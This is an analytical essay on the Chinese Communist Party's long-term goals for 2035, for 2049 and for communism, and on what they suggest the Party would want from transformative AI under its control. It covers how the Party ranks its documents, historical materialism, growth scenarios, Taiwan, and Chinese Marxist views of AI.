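# The Chinese Communist Party's long-term goals and what they suggest about a world after AGI

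## What does a reader need to know about the Party's goals and about transformative AI?

The Chinese Communist Party (CCP), officially the Communist Party of China (CPC), has governed the People's Republic of China since the state was founded in 1949. It has about 100 million members and directs the government, the army and the courts. It also publishes aims that reach decades ahead, which few governing parties do. These aims are the obvious place to start in working out what the Party would want if it controlled AI that carried out its wishes. Much of the difficulty is deciding how far to trust them as evidence.

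### The stated aims

The Communist Party of China (2022) set out layers of aims in the opening part of its constitution, in the version that its 20th National Congress adopted in October 2022.

| Due | Aim | How the Party dates it |
|---|---|---|
| 2035 | Socialist modernization: economic and institutional development under Party leadership, "basically" complete | An exact year |
| 2049 | The Second Centenary Goal: a "great modern socialist country", and with it national rejuvenation | "The middle of this century"; the People's Republic turns one hundred in 2049 |
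| No date | Communism, the Party's "highest ideal and ultimate goal" | Only once socialist society is "fully developed and highly advanced" |

National rejuvenation is the Party's name for restoring China to wealth, strength and standing. The Party wants China to be "prosperous, strong, democratic, culturally advanced, harmonious, and beautiful" by 2049, though nearly every word in that list needs interpreting. In the Marxist tradition, communism means a classless society that provides for people according to their needs. Alongside modernization, the Party names two other historic tasks, reunification with Taiwan and world peace with common development, but sets no separate date for either.

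The Party says China is in the primary stage of socialism, a long early period that began in the mid-1950s and "will take over a century". By that count, China would still be in the primary stage in 2049, or only just leaving it, and communism would come later.

### Which texts carry weight

The Party's regulations on internal rules give the Party constitution the highest force of any Party rule. Only the Party's national congress, which meets every five years, can change it. China's state constitution is a separate document, which the legislature amends.

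The next document is the report that the general secretary delivers to each congress. Xi Jinping, who has led the Party since 2012, delivered the report to the 20th congress, *Hold High the Great Banner of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics* (Xi 2022), "on behalf of the 19th Central Committee". The Central Committee has about two hundred full members and acts for the congress between its meetings. The report is a collective text that a drafting group works on for months.

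Resolutions and decisions of the Central Committee rank just below the congress report. The committee held seven plenary sessions in the five years that Xi reviewed, and he listed some of the results: changes to the state constitution, a reform of Party and state institutions, the third resolution on Party history, and a five-year plan together with objectives for 2035. For a five-year plan, the Central Committee sets the direction, the government fills in the targets, and the legislature votes on it. A plan has less authority than a congress report but is far more concrete, with figures that officials have to answer for.

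Leaders' speeches are harder to rank because their authority depends largely on who spoke, to whom, and whether the Party press printed the text. The Party sometimes publishes a speech by the general secretary months or years after he gave it, so the timing of the release also matters. Many of these speeches appear in *Qiushi*, the Central Committee's theory journal. Other articles there and in similar journals, which explain and defend the current line, rank lower. Individual scholars, including those who teach at Party schools, rank lowest. They try out ideas, disagree with one another and speak only for themselves. Foreign readers like to quote them, probably because they write more plainly than the Party does.

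Below the constitution, this order is a working convention among people who study Party texts. It is a rough guide to authority, but the most authoritative documents are also the vaguest, so it doesn't show how informative a text is. Policies endorsed in high-ranking documents can also be dropped. In his October 2022 congress report, Xi praised the Party because it had "tenaciously pursued a dynamic zero-Covid policy", and within eight weeks the government had dropped most of that policy. The dates and aims in the table did not change, which is a reason to treat congress reports as better evidence of the Party's goals than of its methods.

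### Historical materialism, with a steam engine

The Party's aims rest on Karl Marx's theory of history, historical materialism. Party documents use its terms throughout, usually without explaining them. The theory starts from how a society produces what it lives on. The productive forces are the workers, tools, materials and knowledge used in production. The relations of production are who owns the means of production, who directs the work, and how people share the product. The superstructure, which comprises laws, political institutions and ideas, rests on this economic system. According to Marx, productive forces tend to grow. A given set of relations helps them grow for a time and then holds them back. At that point new relations replace the old ones, and the superstructure changes with them. Marx's most compact statement of the theory is in his 1859 preface to *A Contribution to the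 Critique of Political Economy*.

The steam engine is the standard example. In the middle of the eighteenth century, many English families spun and wove at home, often on their own wheels and looms and at hours they set themselves. A steam engine cost far more than they could pay. It could drive hundreds of machines through shafts and belts, so the machines had to stand close to it. Whoever could afford the engine and the building owned the means of production, and other people came there to work for a wage, by the clock. This changed the relations of production, and the superstructure changed after them. Parliament gave seats to Manchester and other factory towns in 1832, passed laws on factory hours, and in 1846 repealed the Corn Laws, which had protected landowners' income. In *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847), Marx associated the hand mill with the feudal lord and the steam mill with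 the industrial capitalist.

But water wheels drove the first cotton factories, decades before steam took over. Andreas Malm argues in *Fossil Capital* (2016) that mill owners switched to steam while water was still cheaper, because steam engines could be placed in towns, where many people were looking for work. If he is right, the relations of production at least partly determined which technology was adopted. Similarly, AI's current owners may shape its development at least as much as AI changes ownership.

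The constitution of the Communist Party of China turns Marx's theory into a programme of work. The "basic tasks" are to "further release and develop the productive forces" and to reform whatever in the relations of production and the superstructure does not suit them. Marx expected the class that profits from the old relations to resist until a revolution removes it, but the Party proposes to make these changes itself and stay in charge throughout. The Party also affirms that Marxism-Leninism "reveals the laws governing the development of the history of human society". People who believe this will tend to see their ultimate goal as a finding about where history leads and only partly as a choice, which affects how open they are to arguments about it.

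The Party and its doctrine are part of the superstructure, so if AI changes production as much as steam did, Marx's theory gives a reason to expect both to change too. If the Party tried to keep them fixed, it would be working against its own account of history. The Party holds that its doctrine changes with the times. Its members must uphold Xi Jinping Thought, the doctrine named after the current leader and part of its constitution since 2017, and must also "constantly" develop it. It is harder to say whether that development could ever change the Party's ultimate goals.

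### Transformative AI, AGI, lock-in and reflection

Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, regardless of how it works or how clever it is. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by ability, as AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Looser definitions are common. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, defines AGI as human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks, which is loose enough that people can argue over whether existing systems qualify.

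Either AGI or transformative AI could exist without the other. Narrower systems might transform an economy if firms used enough of them, and an AGI might change little if running it cost more than hiring people. Similarly, CNAS argues that a government that built AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, task by task and at an acceptable cost, and might sometimes fail.

Value lock-in means that one set of values governs for a very long time and is very hard to change. The philosopher William MacAskill popularized the term in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Even a lock-in of today's best ideas would shut out whatever later generations might learn. In the past, ruling values have usually lost their hold because rulers died and their successors thought differently, officials stopped believing, soldiers refused orders, or a foreign army arrived. AI that carried out its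 holder's wishes for centuries, without ageing or doubting, could remove several of these causes of change.

Moral reflection is the open examination of which ends are worth pursuing, with the possibility of adopting different ones. It goes further than learning which policies work, and a party can hold study sessions every week without doing it. If officials compare two tax reforms to see which would better serve common prosperity, the Party's goal of a more equal distribution of wealth, they are weighing means. They would be engaged in moral reflection if they asked how much equality is worth when it conflicts with liberty, if people who disagreed could say so, and if the answer could change the goal.

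### The premise

Asking what the Party would want assumes two things without predicting either. One is that people can control the AI, which may be false. CNAS thinks AGI could shift power between the United States and China in five ways, one of which is "large-scale misalignment or loss of control". The others are economic growth, influence over information, new weapons and political after-effects. If control failed badly enough, neither the Party's goals nor anyone else's would matter much.

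The other assumption is that the Party controls the AI. Chinese companies build China's models, so the Party would have to take control of what a company has made. The assumption also does not specify who within the Party would control the AI. An AI that answered only to the general secretary might serve quite different goals from one that answered to the whole Central Committee. The Party also might not be the only one with AGI. CNAS considers a phase in which both countries have it, and finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, although the goal of AGI does not guide the Chinese AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley.

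As of late 2026, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese models about six to seven months behind the American frontier, or about two months more counting models that American companies have built but not released. The gap in test scores varies by measure. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a difference of 3 per cent on one benchmark in October, while Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports a Chinese score of 47 against an American score of 65 on a broader index in November.

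### Words, wishes and future conduct

People who argue about the Party's intentions often confuse what the Party says, what its leaders want, and what a future leadership with far greater power would do. A patient reader can establish what the Party says, because its texts are public and it is fairly clear how they rank in authority.

Outsiders cannot directly observe what the leaders want. The leaders may mean what they publish, or they may use the published aims to justify their rule and care mainly about staying in power. Most of their statements fit both readings. Xi told the Party congress in 2022 that ten years earlier some members "were wavering in their political conviction" and that the problems of the time had undermined "the Party's long-term governance". Either a sincere Marxist or a man who cared only about control could have said that. The leaders' conduct is better evidence,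 especially when a stated aim conflicted with the Party's hold on power and they had to give something up.

Future conduct is even harder to infer, and knowing what the present leaders think would not be enough to predict it. Xi was born in 1953 and would turn 96 in 2049, when the Second Centenary Goal falls due, so other people will almost certainly be in charge by then. Their circumstances may differ from today's leaders' even more than their opinions do. Today's leaders need taxpayers, engineers, soldiers and foreign customers, and some of their promises may reflect that need. For instance, the Party's constitution gives market forces the "decisive role" in allocating resources. The leaders may think markets are good, or they may tolerate markets because central planning failed, and would return to planning if AI made it work. The constitution's wording is consistent with either explanation.

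## What would the Party count as completed national rejuvenation in 2049?

The Party has not published a test for completed rejuvenation. The only firm number it has published is a target for income per head in 2035. For 2049 it describes a country that is rich, well governed, pleasant to live in and ahead of others, and the Party will decide when China fits that description. AI could supply some of this quickly. The rest depends on how China compares with other countries, so more output would not necessarily bring it closer.

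### From Sun Yat-sen to Xi Jinping

The idea of national rejuvenation is older than the Party. In the 1860s the scholar Feng Guifen hoped for a "mid-dynastic revival" of the Qing, China's last dynasty. In 1894 Sun Yat-sen, later the first president of the Chinese republic, called on his countrymen to "reinvigorate" the country. ChinaFile's *Rejuvenation (复兴)*, an excerpt from *Wealth and Power* by the China scholars Orville Schell and John Delury, traces the idea from these men to the present. Its advocates gave much the same diagnosis throughout, that China had once been great, that foreign powers had humiliated it from the Opium War of 1840 onwards, and that it needed wealth and arms to recover.

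Under Mao Zedong, the Party's declared aim was communism, to be reached through class struggle, and it adopted rejuvenation as a goal only later. The Center for Strategic Translation's *Great Rejuvenation of the Chinese Nation*, a glossary entry on the term, says general secretaries have called rejuvenation the Party's central mission since 1987, when Zhao Ziyang led the Party. Beijing Review, a state magazine, instead credits Jiang Zemin, who used the phrase "great rejuvenation" in a 2001 speech. The magazine may have passed over Zhao for political reasons, since the Party removed him in 1989 for opposing the crackdown on the Tiananmen protests. In 1991, Jiang had already described a century of Chinese effort as "making our motherland strong, the people prosperous, and the nation immensely rejuvenated". The phrase became common after 2001. The National Interest's *China's Nationalist Heritage*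 lists a television series, a three-volume book and a "song-and-dance epic", all called "Road to Rejuvenation".

The 1987 congress also produced a timetable. According to Beijing Review (2017), Deng Xiaoping's three-step strategy was to double the 1980 national product and give people enough food and clothing, then to quadruple the 1980 figure by the end of the century, and then to raise output per head to the level of "medium-developed countries" by the middle of the next century. These goals concerned output and living standards. The last one compared China only with medium-developed countries, and China could reach it without any other country falling behind. The 1997 congress, under Jiang, kept the date and promised "basic modernization by the middle of the next century", according to China Daily (2010).

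Two weeks after becoming leader in November 2012, Xi took the rest of the Party's top committee to an exhibition in Beijing, also called "The Road to Rejuvenation", and gave a short speech there. In the speech, *National Rejuvenation*, Xi (2012) tied the dream of rejuvenation to two goals with anniversary deadlines, which the Party calls the Two Centenary Goals. China would be a "moderately prosperous society" by 2021, when the Party turned one hundred, and a modern socialist country by 2049. The dream "will then be realized", he said, so in this speech China achieves rejuvenation by meeting the second goal. He did not mention Taiwan or world leadership. He gave safety as the reason for wanting strength: "backwardness left us vulnerable to attack, whereas only development makes us strong".

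In 2017 the Party moved its target date for "basically" achieving modernization to 2035, about 15 years ahead of the old schedule, according to Xinhua's *Xi unveils plan to make China ‘great modern socialist country’* (2017). Xi then set a more ambitious goal for the middle of the century, which was to make China "a global leader in terms of composite national strength and international influence". An account by the Chinese government (2017) says that this goal exceeds the earlier plan.

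Rapid growth made the change possible but may not fully explain it. *Xi Jinping Opens 19th Party Congress Proclaiming a New Era*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the new date, exactly halfway between 2021 and 2049, as Xi's own stake in the ground. Whatever the motive, when China ran ahead of schedule, the Party brought the old goal forward and put a harder one in its place. This is only one case, but it is probably the best available guide to what the Party would do if AI put China ahead of schedule again.

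### What the Party asks for

It helps to divide the Party's aims into absolute and positional goals. All countries can make progress on an absolute goal, such as better health, at the same time. A positional goal concerns strength, rank or leadership, which one country gains at others' expense. The economist Fred Hirsch popularized the distinction in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). His examples of positional goods include top jobs and houses in quiet places, which stay scarce however rich a society gets. The table draws on Xi's congress reports of 2017 and 2022 and on the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030).

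| Item | By 2035 | By mid-century | Can it be measured? | Kind of goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Output per head at twice the 2020 level, above $20,000 | No figure | Yes | Absolute |
| Daily life and health | "Better and happier lives"; fair access to public services | "Happier, safer, and healthier lives" | Partly, for example by life expectancy | Absolute |
| Environment | Carbon emissions past their peak and falling | "New heights" of ecological advancement | Mostly | Absolute |
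| Common prosperity | "More notable and substantive progress" | "Basically achieved" | Yes, but the Party sets no threshold | Absolute between countries; about shares within China |
| Technology | Among the most innovative countries, and self-reliant | Part of overall strength | Partly, by research spending or patents | Mixed |
| Armed forces | "Basic modernization" | "World-class" | No public test | Mostly positional |
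| International standing | A large rise in influence | A country that "leads the world" | No agreed measure | Positional |
| Taiwan | No date | No separate date | Yes, roughly | Only one government can have the final say |

Income is the clearest item, though the Party took some time to make it clear. Xi (2020), in *Major Points on the Recommendations of the CPC Central Committee*, told the committee that some regions and departments had asked for an explicit goal of doubling output or income by 2035. The drafters thought doubling was feasible but left it out because the world economy was too uncertain and they wanted officials to focus on the quality of growth. The 2022 congress report therefore described the income goal only as "on par with that of a mid-level developed country".

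The Party has settled on a fixed standard for a "mid-level developed country". Xinhua's *What does China's 2035 per capita GDP goal of "mid-level developed country"* (2025) explains that the benchmark is the year 2020, when the International Monetary Fund listed 39 developed economies and most of them produced more than $20,000 per head. China produced a little over $10,000, so it has to double its output per head. Before the Party settled on this, the phrase could have meant a standard that rises as other countries grow. *How Fast Will China Grow Over Next 15 Years?*, from the Shanghai financial news service Yicai, points out that the median high-income country had grown by 2.8 per cent a year over the previous 15 years and was unlikely to stop growing while China caught up.

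Income alone doesn't determine which countries count as developed, though. Yicai's *What’s Driving China’s 15th Five-Year Plan?* notes that Saudi Arabia and Kuwait are richer than Spain and Greece but don't count as advanced economies. Still, the Party has shown that it can turn a relative goal into an absolute one.

The Party has not said how it would measure the goal at the top of its mid-century list, which is to lead in composite national strength. This is a Chinese term for a country's economic, military, technological and other power added together. Chinese scholars have built several indexes of it, with different weights, but the Party has not adopted any of them as its test. The meaning of "lead" is also unclear. The official English translation of 2017 has China becoming "a global leader", while that of 2022 has a China that "leads the world". Both translate the same Chinese adjective,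 *lingxian*, which can mean either one of several front-runners or the one in front. Only the second meaning would require China to be ahead of the United States.

It is also unclear what rejuvenation would restore. Carrai (2020), in *Chinese Political Nostalgia and Xi Jinping's Dream of Great Rejuvenation*, observes that scholars and political elites disagree about what the dream contains, and calls Xi's reading of China's history selective. Restoration could be defined exactly as regaining the share of world output that China had in 1820, but the Party's published targets do not include this. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that share at about a third, while Xi reported a share of 18.5 per cent in 2022.

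The First Centenary Goal suggests how the Party will handle the vagueness of the 2049 goal. In October 2020 Xi told the Central Committee that it would review progress early the next year and then announce that China had become moderately prosperous "in all respects". He was already confident of the result, and the Party made the announcement in 2021. It had real achievements to cite, above all the end of rural poverty as defined by the Party's own poverty line. The pandemic left the economy a few per cent short of the Party's target of doubling 2010 output by 2020, but this did not delay the announcement. I expect the Party to treat 2049 in much the same way: it will make a serious effort beforehand, judge the results generously and declare success on time.

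### What the 15th Five-Year Plan changed

The plan of March 2026 mostly confirms the timetable. The *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, translated into English by EUCLERA, a project on Chinese legal reform, contains an explicit promise to double output per head from its 2020 level by 2035. Xi's drafters had avoided such an explicit promise in 2020. The plan sets no fixed growth rate for the five years. Growth is to stay "within a reasonable range", and the government will set a target each year.

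Of the plan's twenty main indicators, eight are binding on officials. Seven of these cover the environment, grain and energy, and the eighth is years of schooling. The other twelve, such as life expectancy (from 79.25 years to 80) and research spending (up by more than 7 per cent a year), are expectations. No indicator measures the gap between rich and poor, even though Xi has called common prosperity "our ultimate goal in social and economic development". Incomes are supposed to grow in step with the economy, but that could happen without the gap ever closing. No indicator covers military strength or international standing either.

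A change in the wording of the 2035 objectives may matter more than the numbers. In 2022, Xi's first objective for 2035 was to increase economic strength, technological capabilities and composite national strength. In the equivalent sentence of the new plan, the Party also promises a "substantial leap" in national defence capabilities and international influence, and it puts these ahead of income per head and a happier life. Military modernization was already an objective for 2035, but further down the list, and international influence had been mainly a goal for the middle of the century. The order of words in one sentence is weak evidence of a change in priorities, although Party drafters spend months on such sentences.

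### Is Taiwan a condition?

Taiwan does not appear in Xi's 2012 speech or in the lists of objectives for 2035 and mid-century. Reunification is a separate task in the Party constitution, with no date attached. On a literal reading of these texts, China could meet every mid-century objective while Taiwan still governed itself.

Few people who follow Chinese politics would expect the Party to count rejuvenation as complete without Taiwan. Xi has repeatedly called complete reunification a requirement of national rejuvenation, which implies that it must happen by 2049 if rejuvenation is to be complete by then. The Party leaves its audience to draw that conclusion. A published deadline would force some future leadership either to act or to admit failure, and the Party has little to gain from committing itself in this way. The new plan discusses Taiwan in half of its second-to-last part, under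 a heading about "peaceful development" and "advancement of national reunification", but none of its twenty indicators concerns Taiwan.

The Party also has some freedom to decide what would count as reunification. It could insist on governing Taiwan directly or accept a looser political settlement. A leadership that wanted to celebrate rejuvenation in 2049 without a war could even fall back on the constitution's wording and treat reunification as a separate task, still under way. That would be embarrassing after everything Xi has said, but he would no longer be leader by then.

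### The income goal at 20 per cent growth

An economy growing at a yearly rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, so doubling in 15 years takes growth of 4.7 per cent a year. Yicai's *China’s 4.5% to 5% Growth Target Supports Plan to Double Per-Capita GDP* puts China's average growth at 5.4 per cent a year from 2021 to 2025, which multiplies output by about 1.3. Output per head has to grow by a further factor of about 1.54 to complete the doubling.

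| Growth in output per head | Years to double | Years to finish the 2035 goal, counted from the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.7% | 15 | 9.4 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 4.5 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 1.6 |

The official arithmetic is correct. For output per head to grow by a factor of 1.54 over ten years, it must grow by 4.4 per cent a year. Total output can grow slightly more slowly because the population is shrinking. In an official book seen by Reuters, the assumed fall in population is 0.2 per cent a year and the required growth in total output is 4.17 per cent. The growth target for 2026 is 4.5 to 5 per cent, so China can meet the goal without transformative AI if growth doesn't slow much. The plan lists reasons why it might, including weak demand, the property sector and local government debt.

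Suppose AI raises growth to 20 per cent a year from the start of 2028. No large economy has sustained anything like that rate, so this is an assumption, not a forecast. China would then reach its 2035 income goal in late 2029. If the boom lasted until the end of 2035, output per head would be about six times its 2020 level. That is more than $60,000 in 2020 prices, close to US output per head in 2020.

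Some of the other measurable goals would follow, because a government with that much money can afford hospitals, pensions and clean power stations. Others would lag. The average schooling of working-age people rises only as younger cohorts replace older ones, which economic growth can't speed up, and people live longer only as treatments reach them and work. Still, the Party could plausibly meet most of its absolute goals years early.

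Its rank is another matter. In late 2025 Xinhua projected China's output for the year at about $19.76 trillion, and America's was about $30 trillion, so China's economy was roughly two-thirds the size. If both countries grow at 20 per cent, it stays two-thirds the size, however rich everyone becomes. If the American boom starts two years before the Chinese one, and China grows at 4.75 per cent in the meantime, China's economy falls to about half of America's. Chinese people would be better off in each of those years, and by this measure their country would be further from leading the world than when it started. (At purchasing power parity, which adjusts for local prices, China's economy is already the larger of the two. A Party that wanted to declare victory could begin there.)

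### Why the kind of goal matters

If the Party mainly wants absolute goods such as health, comfort and clean air, abundance makes it easier for others to live with, because China and everyone else could have as much as they wanted and would have less to fight about. If it mainly wants to be first, abundance doesn't help, because only one country can be first. Abundance could even make matters worse, since a government that no longer has to spend most of its effort on growth can put more into competition, and AI may offer a lead large enough to be worth competing for. Taiwan presents a similar problem. Growth could make unification more attractive to the Taiwanese or make coercion easier for Beijing, but it cannot give both Beijing and Taipei final authority over the island.

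The Party's positional goals may be less firm than they look. It lived with a low rank for decades, and after the Soviet collapse Deng advised his successors to "avoid the limelight". The phrase "a global leader" also allows for other leaders. And if the Party wants strength as a means to safety, as Xi suggested in 2012, it would have what it wanted once nobody could attack China, even if China weren't ahead of anyone.

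A desire for safety could also lead the Party to seek first place, depending on whether advanced AI favours defence or attack. If defence has the advantage, a country can be safe in second place. But if a country with slightly better AI could disarm its rivals, even a leadership that cared only about safety would feel it had to come first, and its rivals would feel the same. The 2017 revision and the wording of the new plan suggest that rank has become more important to the Party since 2012, but we can't tell from them whether it wants rank for its own sake.

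### After 2049

The Party says very little about what would follow national rejuvenation. Xi's 2012 timetable ended with the dream of rejuvenation coming true, and his 2017 description of mid-century ended with the Chinese nation as "a proud and active member of the community of nations". The five-year plans stop well before mid-century, and the only later aim in the Party constitution is communism. The Party does not discuss in any of these texts what it would do once rejuvenation was complete, or whether people who were already prosperous and secure would still need it to lead them.

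Part of this is ordinary caution, since few governments plan 25 years ahead. But the Party also has a particular difficulty with finishing its goals. The Center for Strategic Translation describes the work of a Leninist party as inherently goal-oriented, with campaigns and career incentives that direct millions of officials toward shared tasks. Without a next task, much of this system would have no purpose. Positional goals are convenient because they are never finished. Income that has doubled can stay doubled with modest effort, but a country that leads the world in 2049 can lose its lead in 2050, so the Party could keep asking for discipline to protect it. If AI delivered the absolute goals in the early 2030s, the Party would face this problem while its present leaders, or people they had chosen, were still in office.

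## Does the Party still aim at communism, and could AI bring it about?

Communism is the only aim the Party has set itself beyond national rejuvenation. In its constitution, the Party calls communism its "highest ideal and ultimate goal" and says the ideal "can be realized only when socialist society is fully developed and highly advanced". Very productive AI would make it harder to dismiss these phrases as ritual, as many foreign readers now do. If reaching that stage of development is mainly a matter of wealth and technology, AI might make it possible within decades, and the Party would have to explain whether it still wanted communism.

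### Two phases and a vanishing state

The constitution does not describe life under communism. The standard description comes from *Critique of the Gotha Programme*, Marx's 1875 notes on the draft programme of a German workers' party. Marx distinguished two phases of communist society, which differ in how people get what they consume.

In the first phase, society owns the means of production in common. It sets aside part of the total product to replace worn-out equipment, expand production and insure against accidents, and another part for administration, schools, health services and people unable to work. Each worker gets a certificate for the hours worked, less a deduction for these common funds, and swaps it for goods that took the same amount of labour to make. If the deduction is a quarter, someone who works 40 hours can take home goods that took 30 hours to make. Marx thought this better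 than capitalism, since nobody could live off owning a factory, but still unfair. A strong worker earns more than a weak one, and a worker with four children has to support more people on the same certificate than a bachelor does.

In the higher phase of communism, people contribute according to their ability and take according to their needs. Marx wrote that this can happen only after the division of labour stops enslaving people and the opposition between mental and physical work disappears. Work must also become "life's prime want" as well as a means of living, and the productive forces must grow, along with the all-round development of individuals, until wealth flows abundantly.

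Lenin called the first phase socialism and kept the word communism for the higher one. Some teaching material, such as that of Liberation School, an American socialist website, still uses the terms this way. By Marx's standard, China has not reached even the first phase, in which the producers "do not exchange their products", because it has markets, wages and private firms. The Party's constitution makes distribution according to work "the mainstay" and allows other forms of distribution alongside it.

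Full communism also has no state, at least in the usual sense. Marxists regard the state as an instrument for one class to hold down another. Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, concluded in 1878 that once classes had gone, the state would lose its function and die out without anyone having to abolish it. The government of people would give way to the administration of things, such as railways. Lenin connected this idea to Marx's two phases in *The State and Revolution* (1917). Communist University's study guide *The Classics, Mature Struggles, Part 5b* (2011) quotes his view that Marx explained the question "most thoroughly" in the *Critique*. Lenin argued that the first phase still needs a state to check how much people work and consume, and that the state can disappear completely only when people take according to need.

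### How communism receded

In August 1958, early in the Great Leap Forward, the Party's leaders resolved that communism in China no longer seemed a remote prospect. Peasants joined people's communes, and many of them ate free of charge in communal kitchens, a rough form of distribution by need. Grain soon ran short, and tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed.

The doctrine of the primary stage, which the Party set out in full at its 1987 congress, made that kind of haste a theoretical error. According to the doctrine, China became socialist in the 1950s without passing through developed capitalism, so it still has to build industry, spread markets and raise productivity, as capitalism did elsewhere, and it may use private firms and wage labour to do it. China cannot skip this stage, which is meant to last a century. Communism remained the goal, but nobody who voted for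 the doctrine could expect to reach it during their working life.

Even the end of the primary stage would not bring communism. Deng said in 1992 that consolidating and developing the socialist system might take a dozen generations or several dozen. At 25 to 35 years per generation, a dozen generations is 300 to 420 years, and three dozen is 900 to 1,260. No living politician can be held to a timetable that long. The Soviet party was less careful, promising in 1961 that it would largely build communism by 1980. Well before then, its theorists were saying that the country had reached a long stage called "developed socialism".

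### Xi's speech of January 2013

Observers commonly read the Party's commitment to communism as a literal aim, an ideal meant to shape Party members' character, or a source of legitimacy that few people believe in.

The best evidence for a literal aim is Xi's speech to the newly elected Central Committee on 5 January 2013, seven weeks after he became leader. In the official English text, *Issues Concerning Socialism with Chinese Characteristics* (Xi, 2024), he said that the work of this and future generations is "all aimed at the realization of communism". He quoted Deng on the dozens of generations and added that only seventy-odd generations separate the present from Confucius. He also insisted that capitalism will fail and socialism will win, though by a long and tortuous route, and that the Party would lose its way without the ideal of communism.

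The setting gives these words some weight. Palladium's *Xi Jinping in Translation* (2019), a translation with commentary, notes that Xi spoke behind closed doors and that *Qiushi* printed a long version only six years later. It also warns that outsiders don't know what changed in between. A leader has less need to recite doctrine to colleagues than to the public, although he still has some reason to do so before several hundred ambitious officials. Party theorists treat the speech as important, and an essay on the Marxism Research Network, a Chinese theory website, calls it a foundational work of Xi Jinping Thought. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who has studied Xi's ideology at length, thinks Xi's convictions are genuine. In Foreign Affairs' *The World According to Xi Jinping*, Rudd relies partly on another speech from 2013, which leaked, in which Xi warned that regimes often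 begin to disintegrate "from the ideological area". But a leader who valued ideology only because it kept regimes in power could just as easily have said the same thing.

Xi says very little in the January speech about what the ultimate goal of communism would involve. He does not mention distribution by need or a society without a state. Palladium's commentary observes that he offers hardly any Marxist argument for calling China's present institutions socialist, and suggests he would probably rather readers not think too hard about the classic texts. He gives "objective criteria" for judging whether officials are committed to communism: whether they serve the people, are first to bear hardship and last to enjoy comfort, work hard and honestly, and are ready to die for the ideal. An official could meet all these criteria without having any opinion about what comes after socialism.

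### Communism as a discipline of the heart

Jiang Shigong, a law professor at Peking University, based an interpretation of communism on this side of Xi's language. His essay appeared in a Guangzhou journal in January 2018, and Ownby and Cheek, in *Jiang Shigong on ‘Philosophy and History’*, present it in English as an attempt to state the new orthodoxy authoritatively. Jiang argues that communism will never again be what it was under Mao, a society to be built at once. He says Xi has turned it into a "Learning of the Heart", the name of a branch of Confucian thought, associated with the philosopher Wang Yangming (1472–1529), that seeks moral truth through self-cultivation. On this reading, communism is chiefly the state of mind that a Party member should bring to their work.

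Jiang reaches this conclusion through history. Marx wanted communism to be a science, so it had to become an actual society that people could inspect. But ideals "lose their original lustre" once somebody tries to build them, as the people's communes showed, and Mao himself began to wonder whether a communist society was a contradiction in terms. Deng then made communism a distant goal, which left people with nothing to believe in, and Western values filled the gap until the political crisis of the late 1980s. Nationalism filled part of it afterwards. Jiang thinks nationalism alone is dangerous for the Party, because a liberal can argue that China needs a liberal constitution to become great again, and a traditionalist can argue that it needs Confucianism. Communism excludes both rivals. Jiang's argument rests on communism's usefulness to the Party, so someone who did not believe in communism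 could accept every step of it.

Jiang does not abandon the future society entirely, since he says communism is "not only" a concrete society of the distant future but also a living spiritual state. In 2013 Xi complained that some comrades think communism unattainable, and he blamed their lack of faith in historical materialism, a theory about how societies change. That complaint is a problem for Jiang, because if communism were only an attitude, nobody could be wrong to doubt that it will arrive.

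### How many believe it?

Xi's complaint also supports the sceptics, because he is unlikely to have spent so much of an early speech on wavering colleagues if there had been few of them. Palladium notes how religious his vocabulary is in Chinese, with demands for "faith", "devout" work and sacrifice, and thinks he is deeply worried about the officials of his generation. Jiang, who defends the Party, concedes that Marxism had survived in mainstream discourse mostly as "empty expressions". An economics professor at a leading Chinese university told Yanis Varoufakis, the economist and former Greek finance minister, that most of his colleagues "pay only lip service to Marxism".

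An ideology that few people believe can still organize behaviour. Václav Havel's essay *The Power of the Powerless* (1978) describes a Czech greengrocer who puts the slogan "Workers of the world, unite!" in his shop window. He does it to show the authorities that he will do as they expect, not because he cares about the workers of the world. Because every other shopkeeper does the same, each of them sees a country that obeys. A Chinese official who praises communism in a study session may be doing something similar.

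Each of these readings can be true of different people. Xi may expect communism literally, a theorist like Jiang may value it for what it does to members, and a county official may never think about it. The readings lead to fairly similar expectations for the next few decades, because a literal believer who thinks communism is several centuries away will govern much as Jiang recommends. AI could make them diverge, because a literal believer would have to ask whether communism was now achievable, while on Jiang's view a rich society would need the discipline of the heart as much as a poor one, and possibly more.

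### What Chinese Marxists say about AI

Some Chinese scholars already connect AI with communism, but they do not speak for the leadership. Xi's 2022 congress report lists AI among new engines of growth but does not suggest that it brings communism closer.

Feng Xiang, a law professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, made the boldest case that AI could bring about communism. In *AI Will Spell The End Of Capitalism* (2018), he argued that markets are tolerable as long as industry gives most people jobs. Once robots take the jobs, he wrote, a few owners of data and machines will collect the income, and only the state can step in. He wanted the state to nationalize AI, arguing that, like nuclear and biochemical weapons, it should not be privately owned. He also thought that AI could allocate resources well enough to make "a planned economy that actually works" possible for the first time. The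 wealth would support everyone, wage labour would end, and "true communist aspirations will be achievable".

The weakest part of Feng's argument is the assumption that a state in control of all advanced AI would share the proceeds. A short reply, Boing Boing's *Chinese law professor*, objects that this requires the Chinese system to shed its corruption, its indifference to human rights and its own oligarchs once abundance arrives. Feng also departs from Marx in wanting "a strong and stable state" without saying when or why it would ever become weaker.

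Wang Shuixing's *The Internal Logic of Intelligent Society, a Community with a Shared Future* (2026) is more orthodox and more cautious. It starts from Marx's remark that workers had to learn to distinguish between machinery and its use by capital. Wang argues that the same AI can make workers superfluous under capitalism or give them free time under socialism. Wang then takes from Engels the argument that societies divided into classes because production barely exceeded what people needed to survive, so almost everyone had to work hard while a few ruled. If AI supplies plenty with little human labour, that reason for class division disappears. Wang concludes that a socialist "smart society" creates "the possibilities and conditions for the realization of communism".

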